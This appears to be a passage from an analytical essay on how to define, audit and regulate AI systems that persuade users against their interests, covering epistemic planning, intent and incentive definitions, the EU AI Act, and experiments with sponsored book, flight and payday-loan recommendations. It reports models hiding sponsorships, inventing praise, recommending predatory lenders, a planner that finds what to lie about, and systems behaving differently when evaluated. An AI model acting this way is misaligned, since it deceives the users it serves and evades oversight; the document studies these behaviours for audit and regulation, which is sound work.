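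The machine has both kinds of belief, but the user has only explicit ones, so she may fail to draw a conclusion from what she believes. Suppose that Maya, the user, and the machine both have the battery's capacity and the headphones' power use on their lists of explicit beliefs. The machine works out that the battery will run down by mid-afternoon, but Maya believes this only if it is also on her list. This model can therefore represent a seller who profits from Maya's poor arithmetic, which the standard models could not.

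The machine's list also contains sentences about the user, such as what she believes and desires. The logic doesn't require these sentences to be true, so strictly speaking the planner has beliefs about her, not knowledge. EVAL defines persuasion in terms of knowledge, so an auditor applying it would have to check the machine's list against the facts. The planner more easily fits the weaker definition suggested earlier, which requires only a correct belief that the message will work.

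When the machine tells the user φ, it adds the sentence "the user believes φ" to its own list:

inform(m, h, φ) = +ₘ△ₕφ

This assumes that she trusts the machine and so believes what it tells her. A plan is a sequence of such messages after which the machine implicitly believes it has reached its goal. A plan can therefore meet the definition and still fail with a real person, who may stop listening partway through.

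### How a program can find a plan

Epistemic planning is the search for actions that will produce certain beliefs in other agents. In dynamic epistemic logic the general problem is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly determine in every case whether a plan exists. A message may leave some people unsure who else received it, which creates beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. Neither the models nor the plans have a maximum size, so a program that has found no plan may never be able to rule one out. Fernandez Davila and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable even for very simple kinds of message.

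They avoid this by restricting the language so that only the machine has implicit beliefs, and none of those beliefs are about implicit beliefs. A sentence such as "Maya believes that the battery lasts" is then either on a list or not, so a program can treat it like any plain fact. The program can therefore translate every formula into propositional logic, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", without making it much longer. Deciding whether a formula can be true is then NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. Good software already exists for problems of this kind.

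Finding a plan may be somewhat harder, because the program has to look for a sequence of messages and confirm that it is sure to work. But telling the user something twice adds nothing to the list, so if the machine has 50 possible messages, no plan needs more than 50 steps.

The drawback is that messages can only add beliefs, not remove them. If Maya already believes that the battery fails and the machine tells her that it lasts, both sentences end up on her list. The planner therefore can't represent talking someone out of a belief, which a salesman often needs to do. Fernandez Davila and colleagues hope to add belief revision later.

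### Choosing a sport

In their example, a doctor has told the user to get regular exercise, and an assistant helps her choose among eight sports. Its list records four desires. She wants a sport on land, of medium intensity and not purely indoors, and if the sport is expensive, she wants one that people can do both alone and in a team. These are three of the eight sports:

| | Where | Intensity | Indoors or outdoors | Cost | Alone or in a team | Danger |
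|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | land | medium | both | high | both | medium |
| Soccer | land | medium | both | medium | team | medium |
| Running | land | high | outdoors | low | alone | medium |

A sport is "ideal" for her if it satisfies all her desires. She potentially intends to take it up if she believes it is ideal and has enough information to justify that belief. The assistant may tell her only things it believes. It must say how dangerous a sport is before it describes any other feature, and it may not call a sport ideal until she has the reasons.

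The assistant plans to tell her, in six messages, that tennis is moderately dangerous, takes place on land, has medium intensity, can be indoors or outdoors, can be played both alone and in a team, and finally is ideal for her. The assistant then believes that she potentially intends to play tennis, which is its goal.

The plan never mentions that tennis is expensive. Her only desire about cost is that an expensive sport should be playable both alone and in a team. Tennis satisfies this desire whatever it costs, so the assistant doesn't need to mention the price. This does no harm if the four desires cover everything she cares about. But if the list omits that she is short of money this year, the assistant will find the same plan and rate it just as successful.

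Soccer also satisfies all four desires, and it costs less. The machine's goal is only that she intend to take up some sport, so a plan for soccer would achieve it equally well. Fernandez Davila and colleagues suggest ordering the sports and trying them one at a time. The order would then determine which sport she hears about. A company that earned a commission on tennis lessons could put tennis first without changing the rest of the program.

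### What ties the machine's goal to the user's good?

A planning problem consists of the machine's information, the messages it can send and a goal, which can be almost any sentence the machine can write on its list. Nothing in this definition refers to what is good for the user. In the sport example, the designers protect the user by defining "ideal" in terms of her desires and by forbidding the assistant to say what it doesn't believe.

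Suppose someone changes the goal to "she potentially intends to take up running". Running is too intense for her but satisfies her other desires. Under the honesty rules, no plan exists, because the machine believes that running is not ideal for her and so can't tell her that it is. Without them, the same search finds a plan with two false statements, that running is of medium intensity and that it is ideal for her. The machine uses its record of her desires to work out which feature it has to lie about.

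This is Maya's case with a different product. The machine's list gives the true intensity of running, and its plan is to make her believe otherwise. An auditor could show from the program alone that it aimed to persuade her of something it believed to be false. So the definitions apply to this system almost literally, with belief in place of knowledge. Anyone with access could turn the helpful version into the harmful one by deleting a few lines of code.

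### Reading knowledge and intention from behaviour

Recommenders and language models that learn from data have no such list. A language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and none of them means "Maya wants an all-day battery". Maya can type that sentence into the conversation, but that doesn't show what the model does with it.

We can still apply the possible-worlds definition of knowledge to the model's variables, but whether the model knows something then depends heavily on which worlds the modeller includes. Suppose the model's input includes test results showing that the battery fails. If the modeller includes only worlds where such results are correct, the model counts as knowing that the battery fails, even if it never uses the results in a computation. If the modeller adds a world where the results are a laboratory mistake, the model no longer counts as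 knowing this.

It seems better to look at what the system does with its information. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* says a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. The paper reviews several ways of making this definition precise. Under Henry Ashton's, which draws on criminal law, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

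By this definition, an assistant that lies to earn a commission intends the sale. It also intends Maya's false belief, if we count a means to the sale as a benefit. But it doesn't intend her disappointment, because it gains nothing from it. To show that it knowingly harmed her, we therefore have to show that it foresaw her disappointment. The same is true of most human swindlers, who want the money and don't care whether their victims suffer.

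Another approach in the same paper is to test whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. An auditor could rerun Maya's conversation many times, changing one thing at a time.

| What the auditor changes | An assistant that aims at the commission | An assistant that repeats the manufacturer's claims |
|---|---|---|
| The commission moves to another pair | praises the other pair's battery | still praises this battery |
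| Maya cares only about comfort | praises this pair's comfort | still praises this battery |
| No pair earns a commission | reports that this battery fails | still praises this battery |

Both assistants tell Maya the same thing in the original conversation and differ only in the reruns. The results would be good evidence about what guides the assistant, whether or not it has an inner life.

One weakness of this method is that a system might behave differently during an audit. Another is that the auditor learns about a general disposition, which may not have been at work in Maya's conversation, although we have the same difficulty with a human salesman and usually manage. A more serious problem is that definitions like Ashton's refer to the system's own picture of the world and its own measure of success, and both are hard to find in a language model. Researchers have had some success in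 simple cases. One group trained a language model only on transcripts of a board game and found evidence that it kept track of the positions on the board. But a system may use concepts that people don't, and its planning may not look like an attempt to influence anyone even when it has that effect. A 2023 paper found no consensus on how to define or measure intent in AI systems.

### Incentives in place of intentions

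Asking a system what it is trying to do doesn't help, because nobody would know whether to trust the answer. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, make this point and therefore define deception without mentioning intention. They adapt a definition that biologists use for animal signals. A system deceives a person if three things are true:

- she registers something from the system, which may include its silence;
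- she responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if a certain claim were true;
- the claim is false.

The system "benefits" if it gets a higher score on whatever its training rewards. The biologists left silence out of their definition because most of the animals they study have no reason to cooperate. Kenton and colleagues added it because people expect an AI system to act in their interests.

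Suppose training rewarded Maya's assistant for sales. When it mentions the award, she buys the headphones. Buying them would be appropriate if the battery lasted, but it doesn't, so under the definition the assistant has deceived her. The definition also counts this as deception if Maya is an optimist who ends up with no belief about the battery, because it depends on what would make her response appropriate rather than on what she believes. EVAL does not count that case as deception about the battery.

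Under the clause about benefit, a false statement that gains the system nothing is a mistake rather than deception. This distinction is useful to engineers, who may never eliminate every mistake but can change what training rewards.

The definition of manipulation has the same structure. The person's response must benefit the system, and it must result from bypassed deliberation, a faulty state of mind, or pressure from a penalty that the system imposes. Kenton and colleagues admit that this may be too broad, since it might cover a joke that works by briefly creating a false belief, or a story with a surprising twist. They would rather know about too many cases than too few, which is sensible when monitoring a system but much less so when accusing a company.

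*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes incentives more exactly, using diagrams in which arrows run from a system's decisions, through features of the world, to its reward. A system has an incentive to control a feature if some path from its decisions to its reward passes through that feature. For example, a recommender chooses a post to suit the user's current state. The post changes her state, which affects how she responds to the next post. If the recommender maximises its total reward over time, it has an incentive to change her into someone who responds more.

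An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never have learned to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a language model that learned from the internet may have picked up high-pressure sales talk by imitation. A path to reward that runs through someone's beliefs is also often harmless. Software that teaches mathematics gets its reward by changing what students believe, and an honest shopping assistant makes sales by giving customers true beliefs about good products. Maya's assistant has the same diagram, so we can't distinguish it from these systems by the incentive alone.

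A further problem is that the commercial motive may come after training, when a company instructs a general language model to sell a particular pair, as Li did when testing slanted questions. The commission goes to the company and has no effect on any score the model received in training. If we say the model still "benefits" whenever it follows instructions, because training rewarded it for doing so, then almost everything an obedient model does benefits it, including passing on a false figure from its instructions. The definition would then no longer separate deception from error.

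### The company that acts through the assistant

We could also ask what the system's designers or operators intended, instead of what the machine intended. Companies hold meetings and keep records, which people know how to investigate. But a system may do things that nobody at the company planned. A recommender that maximises viewing time may learn to start people on a long series of videos because they are reluctant to stop once they have watched for an hour.

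*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* discusses the work of the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who points out that most American law on deceptive trade doesn't require proof of intent, though courts treat intent as key evidence. She adds that companies which personalise their marketing may produce so many versions that they can't monitor them all or find out later what a given customer saw. So the company behind Maya's assistant might not know what the assistant told her.

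Such a company may still be responsible, because it acted through the assistant. Leturc and Bonnet prove a theorem about acting through others, which has the form EᵢᵈEⱼφ → Eᵢφ. Whatever j's actions lead to is true, so Eⱼφ implies φ. This implication holds in every world, so if i's actions lead to Eⱼφ, they also lead to φ. Deliberate effects are effects, so the same is true when i deliberately gets j to act. The reasoning also covers a chain of three. If a company's actions lead the assistant to get Maya to buy, they lead to the purchase.

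Leturc and Bonnet conclude that a manipulator bears some responsibility for illegal acts he gets someone else to commit. The theorem supports only part of this. Its conclusion is Eᵢφ, which covers side effects as well as aims, and the proof would still hold if the manipulator i had not acted deliberately. So it shows that the company was involved in the purchase, but not that anyone should blame it. The theorem also applies only if the company's actions were sure to produce the result, so it doesn't cover releasing an assistant that may or may not mislead a customer.

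*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) uses a STIT logic to separate involvement from knowledge and intention. In the table, [i]φ means that i sees to it that φ in the plain sense, and Iᵢφ means that i intends φ.

| Responsibility | By acting | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ |
| Informational | Kᵢ[i]φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ | φ ∧ Kᵢ¬[i]¬φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ |
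| Motivational | Kᵢ[i]φ ∧ Iᵢ[i]φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ | φ ∧ Kᵢ¬[i]¬φ ∧ Iᵢ¬[i]¬φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ |

The last condition in each formula is that i could have prevented φ. In the lower two rows, i must have been able to do so knowingly. Let φ be "the assistant gives Maya a false belief about the battery". If the assistant repeats a manufacturer's false figure in good faith, it is causally responsible. If it knows that the battery fails, it is informationally responsible. If it also intends to mislead her, it is motivationally responsible.

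The formulas for omissions work well for companies. Suppose the company lets its assistant make claims about batteries without checking them against the test results. It knows it isn't ensuring that the assistant gives Maya no false beliefs, and it could have ensured this by blocking such claims. So if the assistant does give her one, the company is informationally responsible by omission, even if nobody there has ever heard of her. The earlier definitions didn't cover a company that knows some customers will be harmed but not which ones.

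The formula is broad enough that the company satisfies it even if it could have prevented the false belief only by closing the whole service. Ramírez Abarca therefore adds two kinds of duty to settle questions of blame. An agent's objective duty depends on which actions are in fact best, and its subjective duty depends on which are best as far as it knows. An agent deserves the most blame for violating both, less for violating only the subjective duty, and least for violating only the objective one. The assistant with the manufacturer's false figure may have violated only the objective duty, which would put it near the bottom of this scale.

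The result is stranger if φ is the purchase itself. As long as Maya can still walk away, some history remains in which she does, so the assistant has not seen to it that she buys. To be responsible by omission, it must have been able to see to it that she didn't buy. An assistant that places the order itself could have done so by refusing. One that only gives advice could not, because Maya might buy the headphones even if it told her the truth. It therefore bears no responsibility of any kind for the purchase, although it lied to her. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that these conditions make the logic lenient on blameworthy agents. Leturc and Bonnet's logic has no rule that prevents one agent's choice from ruling out another's options, so their theorem can apply to a purchase that Maya makes herself. In a STIT logic, it is safer to hold the assistant responsible for the false belief than for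 the purchase.

The two logics also disagree about side effects. In Leturc and Bonnet's example, the driver who crashed his car for the insurance money did not deliberately kill anyone. In Ramírez Abarca's logic, an agent intends whatever it knows in advance to follow inevitably from something it intends. So if the assistant intends to make the sale, and knows in advance that it can't do so without misleading Maya, it intends to mislead her. This seems too harsh as a general account of intention, since a dentist doesn't intend the pain he knows his patient will feel. It has some appeal for commercial assistants, because a seller shouldn't be able to defend a lie by saying it only wanted the money.

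### The European Union's test

Lawmakers in the European Union have had to settle many of these questions. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 4 February 2025, the European Commission published its interpretation of the article in *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission noted in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

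The table compares the article with the five conditions for persuading Maya against her interests.

| Condition | What Article 5(1)(a) requires | The lie about the battery |
|---|---|---|
| The system knows her preferences | nothing | not needed |
| It changes her beliefs | a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique that appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision | met |
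| The changed belief produces the choice | a decision she would not otherwise have taken | met |
| The choice is bad for her | significant harm to her or someone else, or a reasonable likelihood of it | probably not met |
| The system knows or intends all this | the "objective" or the "effect" of materially distorting behaviour | met |

The article doesn't require the system to know anything about Maya, so it could apply to a system that gave every customer the same false message. Knowledge of her preferences may still matter as evidence, because the guidelines' examples of manipulative techniques include messages tailored to someone's personal data.

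A deceptive technique involves presenting false or misleading information. The Commission takes consumer law as a guide, and there the Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if a seller presents it in a distorting way. So the true remark about the award could qualify. The Commission interprets an informed decision as one that requires an understanding of the available options and their risks and benefits. The optimist who bought the headphones without any belief about the battery didn't have that understanding either.

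The words "objective or effect" make most of the argument about machine intention unnecessary. The European Commission says the objective may belong to the company that built the system, the company that uses it, or the system itself, which may have learned it without anyone intending it to. If none of them had such an objective, the effect is enough. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated and suspends its bad behaviour until the evaluation is over.

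The exceptions do reintroduce something like a mental element. A system that makes incidental factual errors may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. When judging whether harm was reasonably likely, the authorities also consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. This resembles a test of negligence, which EVAL can't express.

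The standard of causation is also looser than EVAL's. The authorities need only a plausible link between the technique and the decision, and an effect that hasn't happened yet can count if it is likely enough. They normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but they can consider a particular person when the manipulation is highly personalised. The sales chatbot that made people more likely to choose a sponsored book could meet this part of the test, even though it may not have persuaded anyone under EVAL's definition.

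The article is much stricter about harm. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must be significant, so John's addiction to the painkiller would probably be enough, while a million customers each wasting $70 on poor headphones probably wouldn't. Harm that builds up gradually can also count. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers such harm but doubts that it will stop a chatbot from worsening someone's mental health over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook also cites growing evidence that labelling a system as AI can make people trust it more.

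The guidelines exclude "lawful persuasion" from the ban. The Commission associates it with clear disclosure, the information people need for an informed decision, respect for their autonomy and control by the user. The ban wouldn't cover the assistant that disclosed its commission and showed Maya excellent test results, although KBE classifies that assistant as coercive. It also wouldn't cover the charity that openly asked for her savings. The assistant that lied about the loud headphones used a deceptive technique and changed her decision, but the article wouldn't apply because it did her no significant harm.

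Consent is no defence once a practice meets all the conditions, according to *Chapter II*, an independent guide to the Act's prohibitions. But consent may affect whether the practice meets them. If Maya asks an assistant to talk her out of impulse purchases and understands how it will do so, the assistant does not seem to impair her ability to make an informed decision.

Maya would do better to challenge the lie about the battery under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an older consumer law that the AI Act leaves in force. An authority has to prove only that a misleading claim was likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy, not that it changed anyone's behaviour. The authority doesn't have to show what the assistant knew about Maya, and a loss of a few dozen dollars is enough.

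## What have experiments with AI recommenders found?

Researchers can test whether a sales message changes what an average consumer buys by randomly choosing who sees it and comparing the purchases of those who do and don't. In 2026 several teams tested AI recommenders, some with real customers and some with invented ones. They found that a chatbot can have a large effect on what people choose, but they had much more difficulty showing that people had chosen badly.

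### Choosing a book

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States and asked each to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The system secretly chose a random fifth of the books each reader saw to count as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got back the five closest matches, one of them sponsored.

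The experiment had five versions. Each reader named any books they thought were being promoted, and the detection score in the table is the share of those books that were sponsored. A reader who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot shows sponsored books first but describes all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
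| Chatbot tries to persuade readers to pick sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, unlabelled, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so placement on the search page had little effect, if any. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference either. Readers chose sponsored books much more often when the chatbot had instructions to persuade them, and the five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

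The neutral and persuasive chatbots had the same interface and both showed sponsored books first, so the 34.4-point gap between them comes from how the chatbot talked about the books. If 26.8% of readers would have picked a sponsored book anyway, then at least 34.4% of those who used the persuasive chatbot picked one because of the persuasion, which is more than half of those who picked one. But nobody can tell which readers these were, because any reader who chose a sponsored book after talking to the persuasive chatbot might have chosen it without encouragement.

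Only 22.3% of readers who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although they then identified the promoted books with 80.1% accuracy. Labels and a warning raised the detection score but did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. That comparison is slightly less reliable than the others because the labelled version ran a few weeks later with newly recruited readers. Still, the 55.5% rate with labels was about twice the rate for the neutral chatbot, so the labels left most of the effect in place.

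Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions made it harder to detect but also less persuasive. A company therefore faces a trade-off between sales and secrecy, at least with these models, which have since been replaced by newer ones.

### How the chatbot persuaded, and what it knew

Salvi and colleagues also examined what the persuasive chatbots wrote, using three language models to check 1,207 conversations for persuasion techniques. They counted a technique as present only if all three models agreed. In the openly persuasive version without labels, the chatbot used superlatives and emotional language for nearly every sponsored book. It described the other books flatly or attached warnings to them.

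Outright false claims were rare, appearing only about 3 points more often for sponsored books than for others. Plausible-sounding claims that nobody could check against the catalogue were much more common, with a gap of 43 points. For example, a chatbot might say that critics adored a novel when the catalogue contains no reviews by critics. EVAL calls such a claim smooth-talking if the model didn't know whether it was true and the claim also meets the strict definition of persuasion.

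The techniques most strongly associated with success made the alternatives look worse. When the chatbot attached warnings to every unsponsored book and to no sponsored one, the conversation was about 21 points more likely to end with a sponsored choice than when it treated both kinds alike, with the other techniques held equal. Flat descriptions of the alternatives were associated with an increase of about 19 points. These figures don't prove that the warnings caused the choices, because the chatbot decided when to use them and may have done so with readers who were already easier to persuade.

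The chatbot also had at least the preferences that readers expressed in conversation, and it used them selectively. It connected sponsored books to a reader's stated tastes or reading history 65 percentage points more often than it did other books. It might tell a reader who said she loved slow-burning mysteries how well the sponsored book suited her, but say nothing similar about a better match.

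This is some evidence that the system knew readers' preferences, but the experiment did not test how well it knew them. A reader who asks for a mystery has said little about how she would rank five mysteries. The experiment also did not compare a chatbot that knew a reader's tastes with one that didn't, so it can't show how much of the influence depended on that knowledge. The sponsored books were random picks from the search results, and an advertiser that matched its books to readers might persuade more of them.

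### Did the readers choose badly?

After choosing a book, readers could keep it or take $1 instead. Salvi and colleagues chose $1 because almost everyone in a pilot took the cash when offered $2. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of readers kept the book, depending on the version, and the versions did not differ significantly. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share keeping the book fell by 1.2 percentage points among readers who had used the search page, which was not significant. It fell by 3.2 points among those who had used the neutral chatbot and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasive versions.

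Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people, since people would readily have given up books they did not really want. This seems right about what the readers thought, but their conviction is weak evidence about whether the books were good for them, because a successful lie also convinces people. Maya would have refused to give up her headphones for a dollar on the day she bought them, when she still believed that the battery lasted.

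The choice between a book and $1 also misses many losses. Suppose the chatbot steers a reader from a book worth $4 to her to one worth $2. She loses $2, but she would turn down the dollar in either case. If the books are worth 80 cents and 10 cents to her, she would take the dollar in either case. The choice detects a loss only when one book is worth more than $1 to her and the other less.

The fall after the explanation is also hard to interpret. The 5-point drop amounts to roughly one in seven of the people who had kept their books. Some of them may have realised that the chatbot had oversold the book. Others may have been annoyed at being steered and rejected a book they would have enjoyed. They learned from the explanation who was promoting the book, but not whether it was good. The fall was just as large among readers who had seen the warning and the labels from the start.

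The system picked the sponsored book at random from five search results that all matched the reader's request, so nothing in the design made sponsored books worse than the others. If the reader couldn't tell which of the five she would like best, following the chatbot's advice left her no worse off on average. But if she would have found the best one herself, she was worse off whenever the advice led her to a different one. The experiment doesn't show which case was more common.

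In a survey after the task, readers who had used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who had searched, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it within a month. The study did not follow up on whether they enjoyed the book. It therefore shows influence on a large scale but leaves open whether the chatbot acted against readers' interests by any of the standards discussed earlier, including later regret.

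### Recommending the dearer flight

Bad choices are easier to identify when two products differ mainly in price. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as travel agents for invented customers. The company running the agent earned a commission on some airlines' flights and instructed the model that it could, but didn't have to, favour them. In the main test, the model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored flight that cost almost twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

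Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64.1% of customers whose circumstances suggested they were well off and to 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

A model that merely follows an instruction may recommend the same flight as one that is after the commission. Wu and colleagues tried to separate these, much as in the audit proposed earlier, by varying both the commission, from 1% to 20%, and the customer's wealth, from $400 to $200,000. They described the probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight as follows:

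P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

Here cₙ and cₛ are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, w is the customer's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The higher β is, the more the extra cost to the customer, relative to her wealth, affects the recommendation. The parameter γ does the same for the company's commission, and α is the model's general tendency to recommend sponsored flights.

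Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. This suggests that many of them were following the suggestion to favour sponsors, rather than trying to earn as much as possible. But a model that already recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time has little room to recommend it more often when the commission rises, so the results may not reveal whether it responds to the commission.

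In another test, the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, but the models still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. When she could afford neither, the rate was 31.5%, although buying the expensive flight would leave her deeper in debt. We would not expect a higher rate in the second case if the models were protecting poor customers. Wu and colleagues suggest that models avoid recommending an unaffordable flight because it is unlikely to sell, which would explain the lower rate when the customer could afford the cheaper one.

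The models misled customers mostly by omission. When a customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when the models mentioned a sponsored flight, on average they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time and left out the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus always gave the price but left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

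The test with the clearest potential for harm concerned payday loans, which are very expensive short-term loans. An invented customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice. Each model had instructions to promote well-known predatory lenders, but only when "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended these lenders. Every other model in the test recommended them more than 60% of the time, even though the instruction gave it a good reason to refuse.

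These results show what models recommend, but the study had no real customers, so it can't show whether people would believe the advice or book the flights. It uses price to measure the customer's interests, which is reasonable if the flights are otherwise equal, but real travellers also care about things like departure times. The study complements the one with books, where real people made choices but nobody knew which choices were bad.

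### Whom the assistant works for

Wu and colleagues also instructed the models to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Most models shifted in the expected direction, though often not all the way. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under almost every instruction, and often more than 90% of the time even when told to put the customer first. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning recommended it much less often, whatever the instruction. Maya's assistant might therefore favor a sponsor even if it were told to serve only her.

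In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), Davood Wadi and Yu Ma also vary whom a shopping agent works for, and conclude that its assigned role can bias it towards sponsored products. Li cautions that the product a model selects in such studies does not measure how well off any person ends up.

Customers may be able to partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Adding a short request (about thirty tokens, or a sentence or two) to the user's message removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model, except for harmful products such as predatory loans, where protection matters most. Customers also have to know to make the request, and most readers in the book experiment never suspected they needed protection.

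### Manipulative methods and changed minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm occurs when manipulation undermines a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when manipulation changes what a person believes or does and the change is against her self-interest. Maya would have to prove something close to outcome harm.

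Google researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person considered a question about public policy, finance or health. In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then discussed the decision with the model. Later they could stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. In the health task they compared two food supplements, and in the policy task they could sign a petition or donate part of their pay.

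The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting someone to prefer one of the funds. One version also had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Another had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

To measure the process, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's responses when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. But people in the two versions of the policy task changed their minds at similar rates, and both groups did so more often than people who read the cards.

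| Task | Compared with reading one-sided cards |
|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model changed more beliefs and produced more petition signatures |
| Finance | Both versions changed more beliefs and led more people to stake their bonus |
| Health | Only the version told to manipulate reversed more beliefs, and the other strengthened existing beliefs less often than the cards did |

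Using more manipulative techniques did not reliably make the model more persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes of mind. The appeals to guilt may not have caused this, since the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so a test in one country may not predict results in another.

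The list of techniques doesn't cover some of the methods discussed earlier. For example, Maya's assistant made no threat or false promise and didn't try to make her feel guilty when it truthfully mentioned the award, so a judge looking for the eight techniques would probably have found none.

The outcome measure also leaves out part of the definition. Akbulut and colleagues count changes in belief and behaviour, but do not check whether a change was bad for the person. The model argued for the risky fund with some people and the steady fund with others, so persuading a cautious pensioner to choose either fund would count as a success. The funds and supplements were also fictitious, so there was no fact about how they would have turned out. The researchers acknowledge this gap, which exists partly because they could not ethically justify causing people real harm.

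### Measuring all five conditions

The following table compares the studies with the five conditions for persuading someone against her interests.

| Condition | Books | Flights | Policy, finance and health |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system knows her preferences | partly shown: it used tastes that readers mentioned | assumed: the prompt described an invented customer | left open |
| It changes her beliefs | assumed from her choice | left open: no real listeners | measured before and after |
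| The changed belief produces the choice | effect of persuasion on choice measured, role of belief assumed | left open: no real choices | beliefs and actions measured, link between them left open |
| The choice is bad for her | left open | assumed from the higher price | left open |
| The system knows or intends all this | aim of promoting books supplied by instructions, knowledge of harm left open | partly tested by varying wealth, commission and instructions | aim supplied by instructions, knowledge of harm left open |

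No column is complete, and combining the best cells from different columns would not complete one, because the people whose beliefs changed in the finance task are not the invented customers who paid too much for a flight. The experiment with slanted questions described earlier calculated a loss for each shopper, but from invented preferences.

A single study could measure all five conditions by using a product whose quality researchers can test. Suppose they recruit people who want headphones, give each of them $100 and let them keep whatever they don't spend. Before using the assistant, each participant makes a series of choices that show how much she would pay for comfort, sound and battery life. A laboratory tests several pairs, and the researchers pick a sponsored pair that is clearly worse for her, by her own trade-offs, than another pair on offer.

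| Condition | What the researchers would do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The system knows her preferences | give the assistant either her own preferences or a stranger's | it tailors its claims to the preferences it received, and misleads her more often when they are hers |
| It changes her beliefs | ask how long she thinks the battery lasts before and after, and pay for accuracy | her estimate becomes less accurate than that of people who met a neutral assistant |
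| The changed belief produces the choice | show a random half the true battery life just before they pay | fewer of them buy the sponsored pair |
| The choice is bad for her | compare her purchase with her earlier trade-offs, and ask again after a month of use | she bought a worse pair by her own ranking and regrets it |
| The system knows or intends all this | vary whether it has the test results and which pair earns the commission | it praises the bad battery despite having the results, and stops when the commission moves |

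Showing participants the true battery life tests whether their belief about it produced their choice, but it also reveals that the assistant was wrong, and they might reject the headphones out of distrust. To separate these effects, the other half of the participants could see a correction to something the assistant said that doesn't matter to them, such as the weight of the box. If only the battery correction changes what people buy, the belief about the battery probably mattered.

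The test of what the assistant knows also needs a further step, because an assistant might have the laboratory results and never use them. The researchers could ask the same model, in a separate conversation with no commission, how satisfied this customer would be with each pair. If its predictions were accurate, it could at least work out that the sale would be bad for her. Accurate predictions would not prove that it did so while selling, but together with its response to the commission, they would make ignorance a poor explanation for its recommendation.

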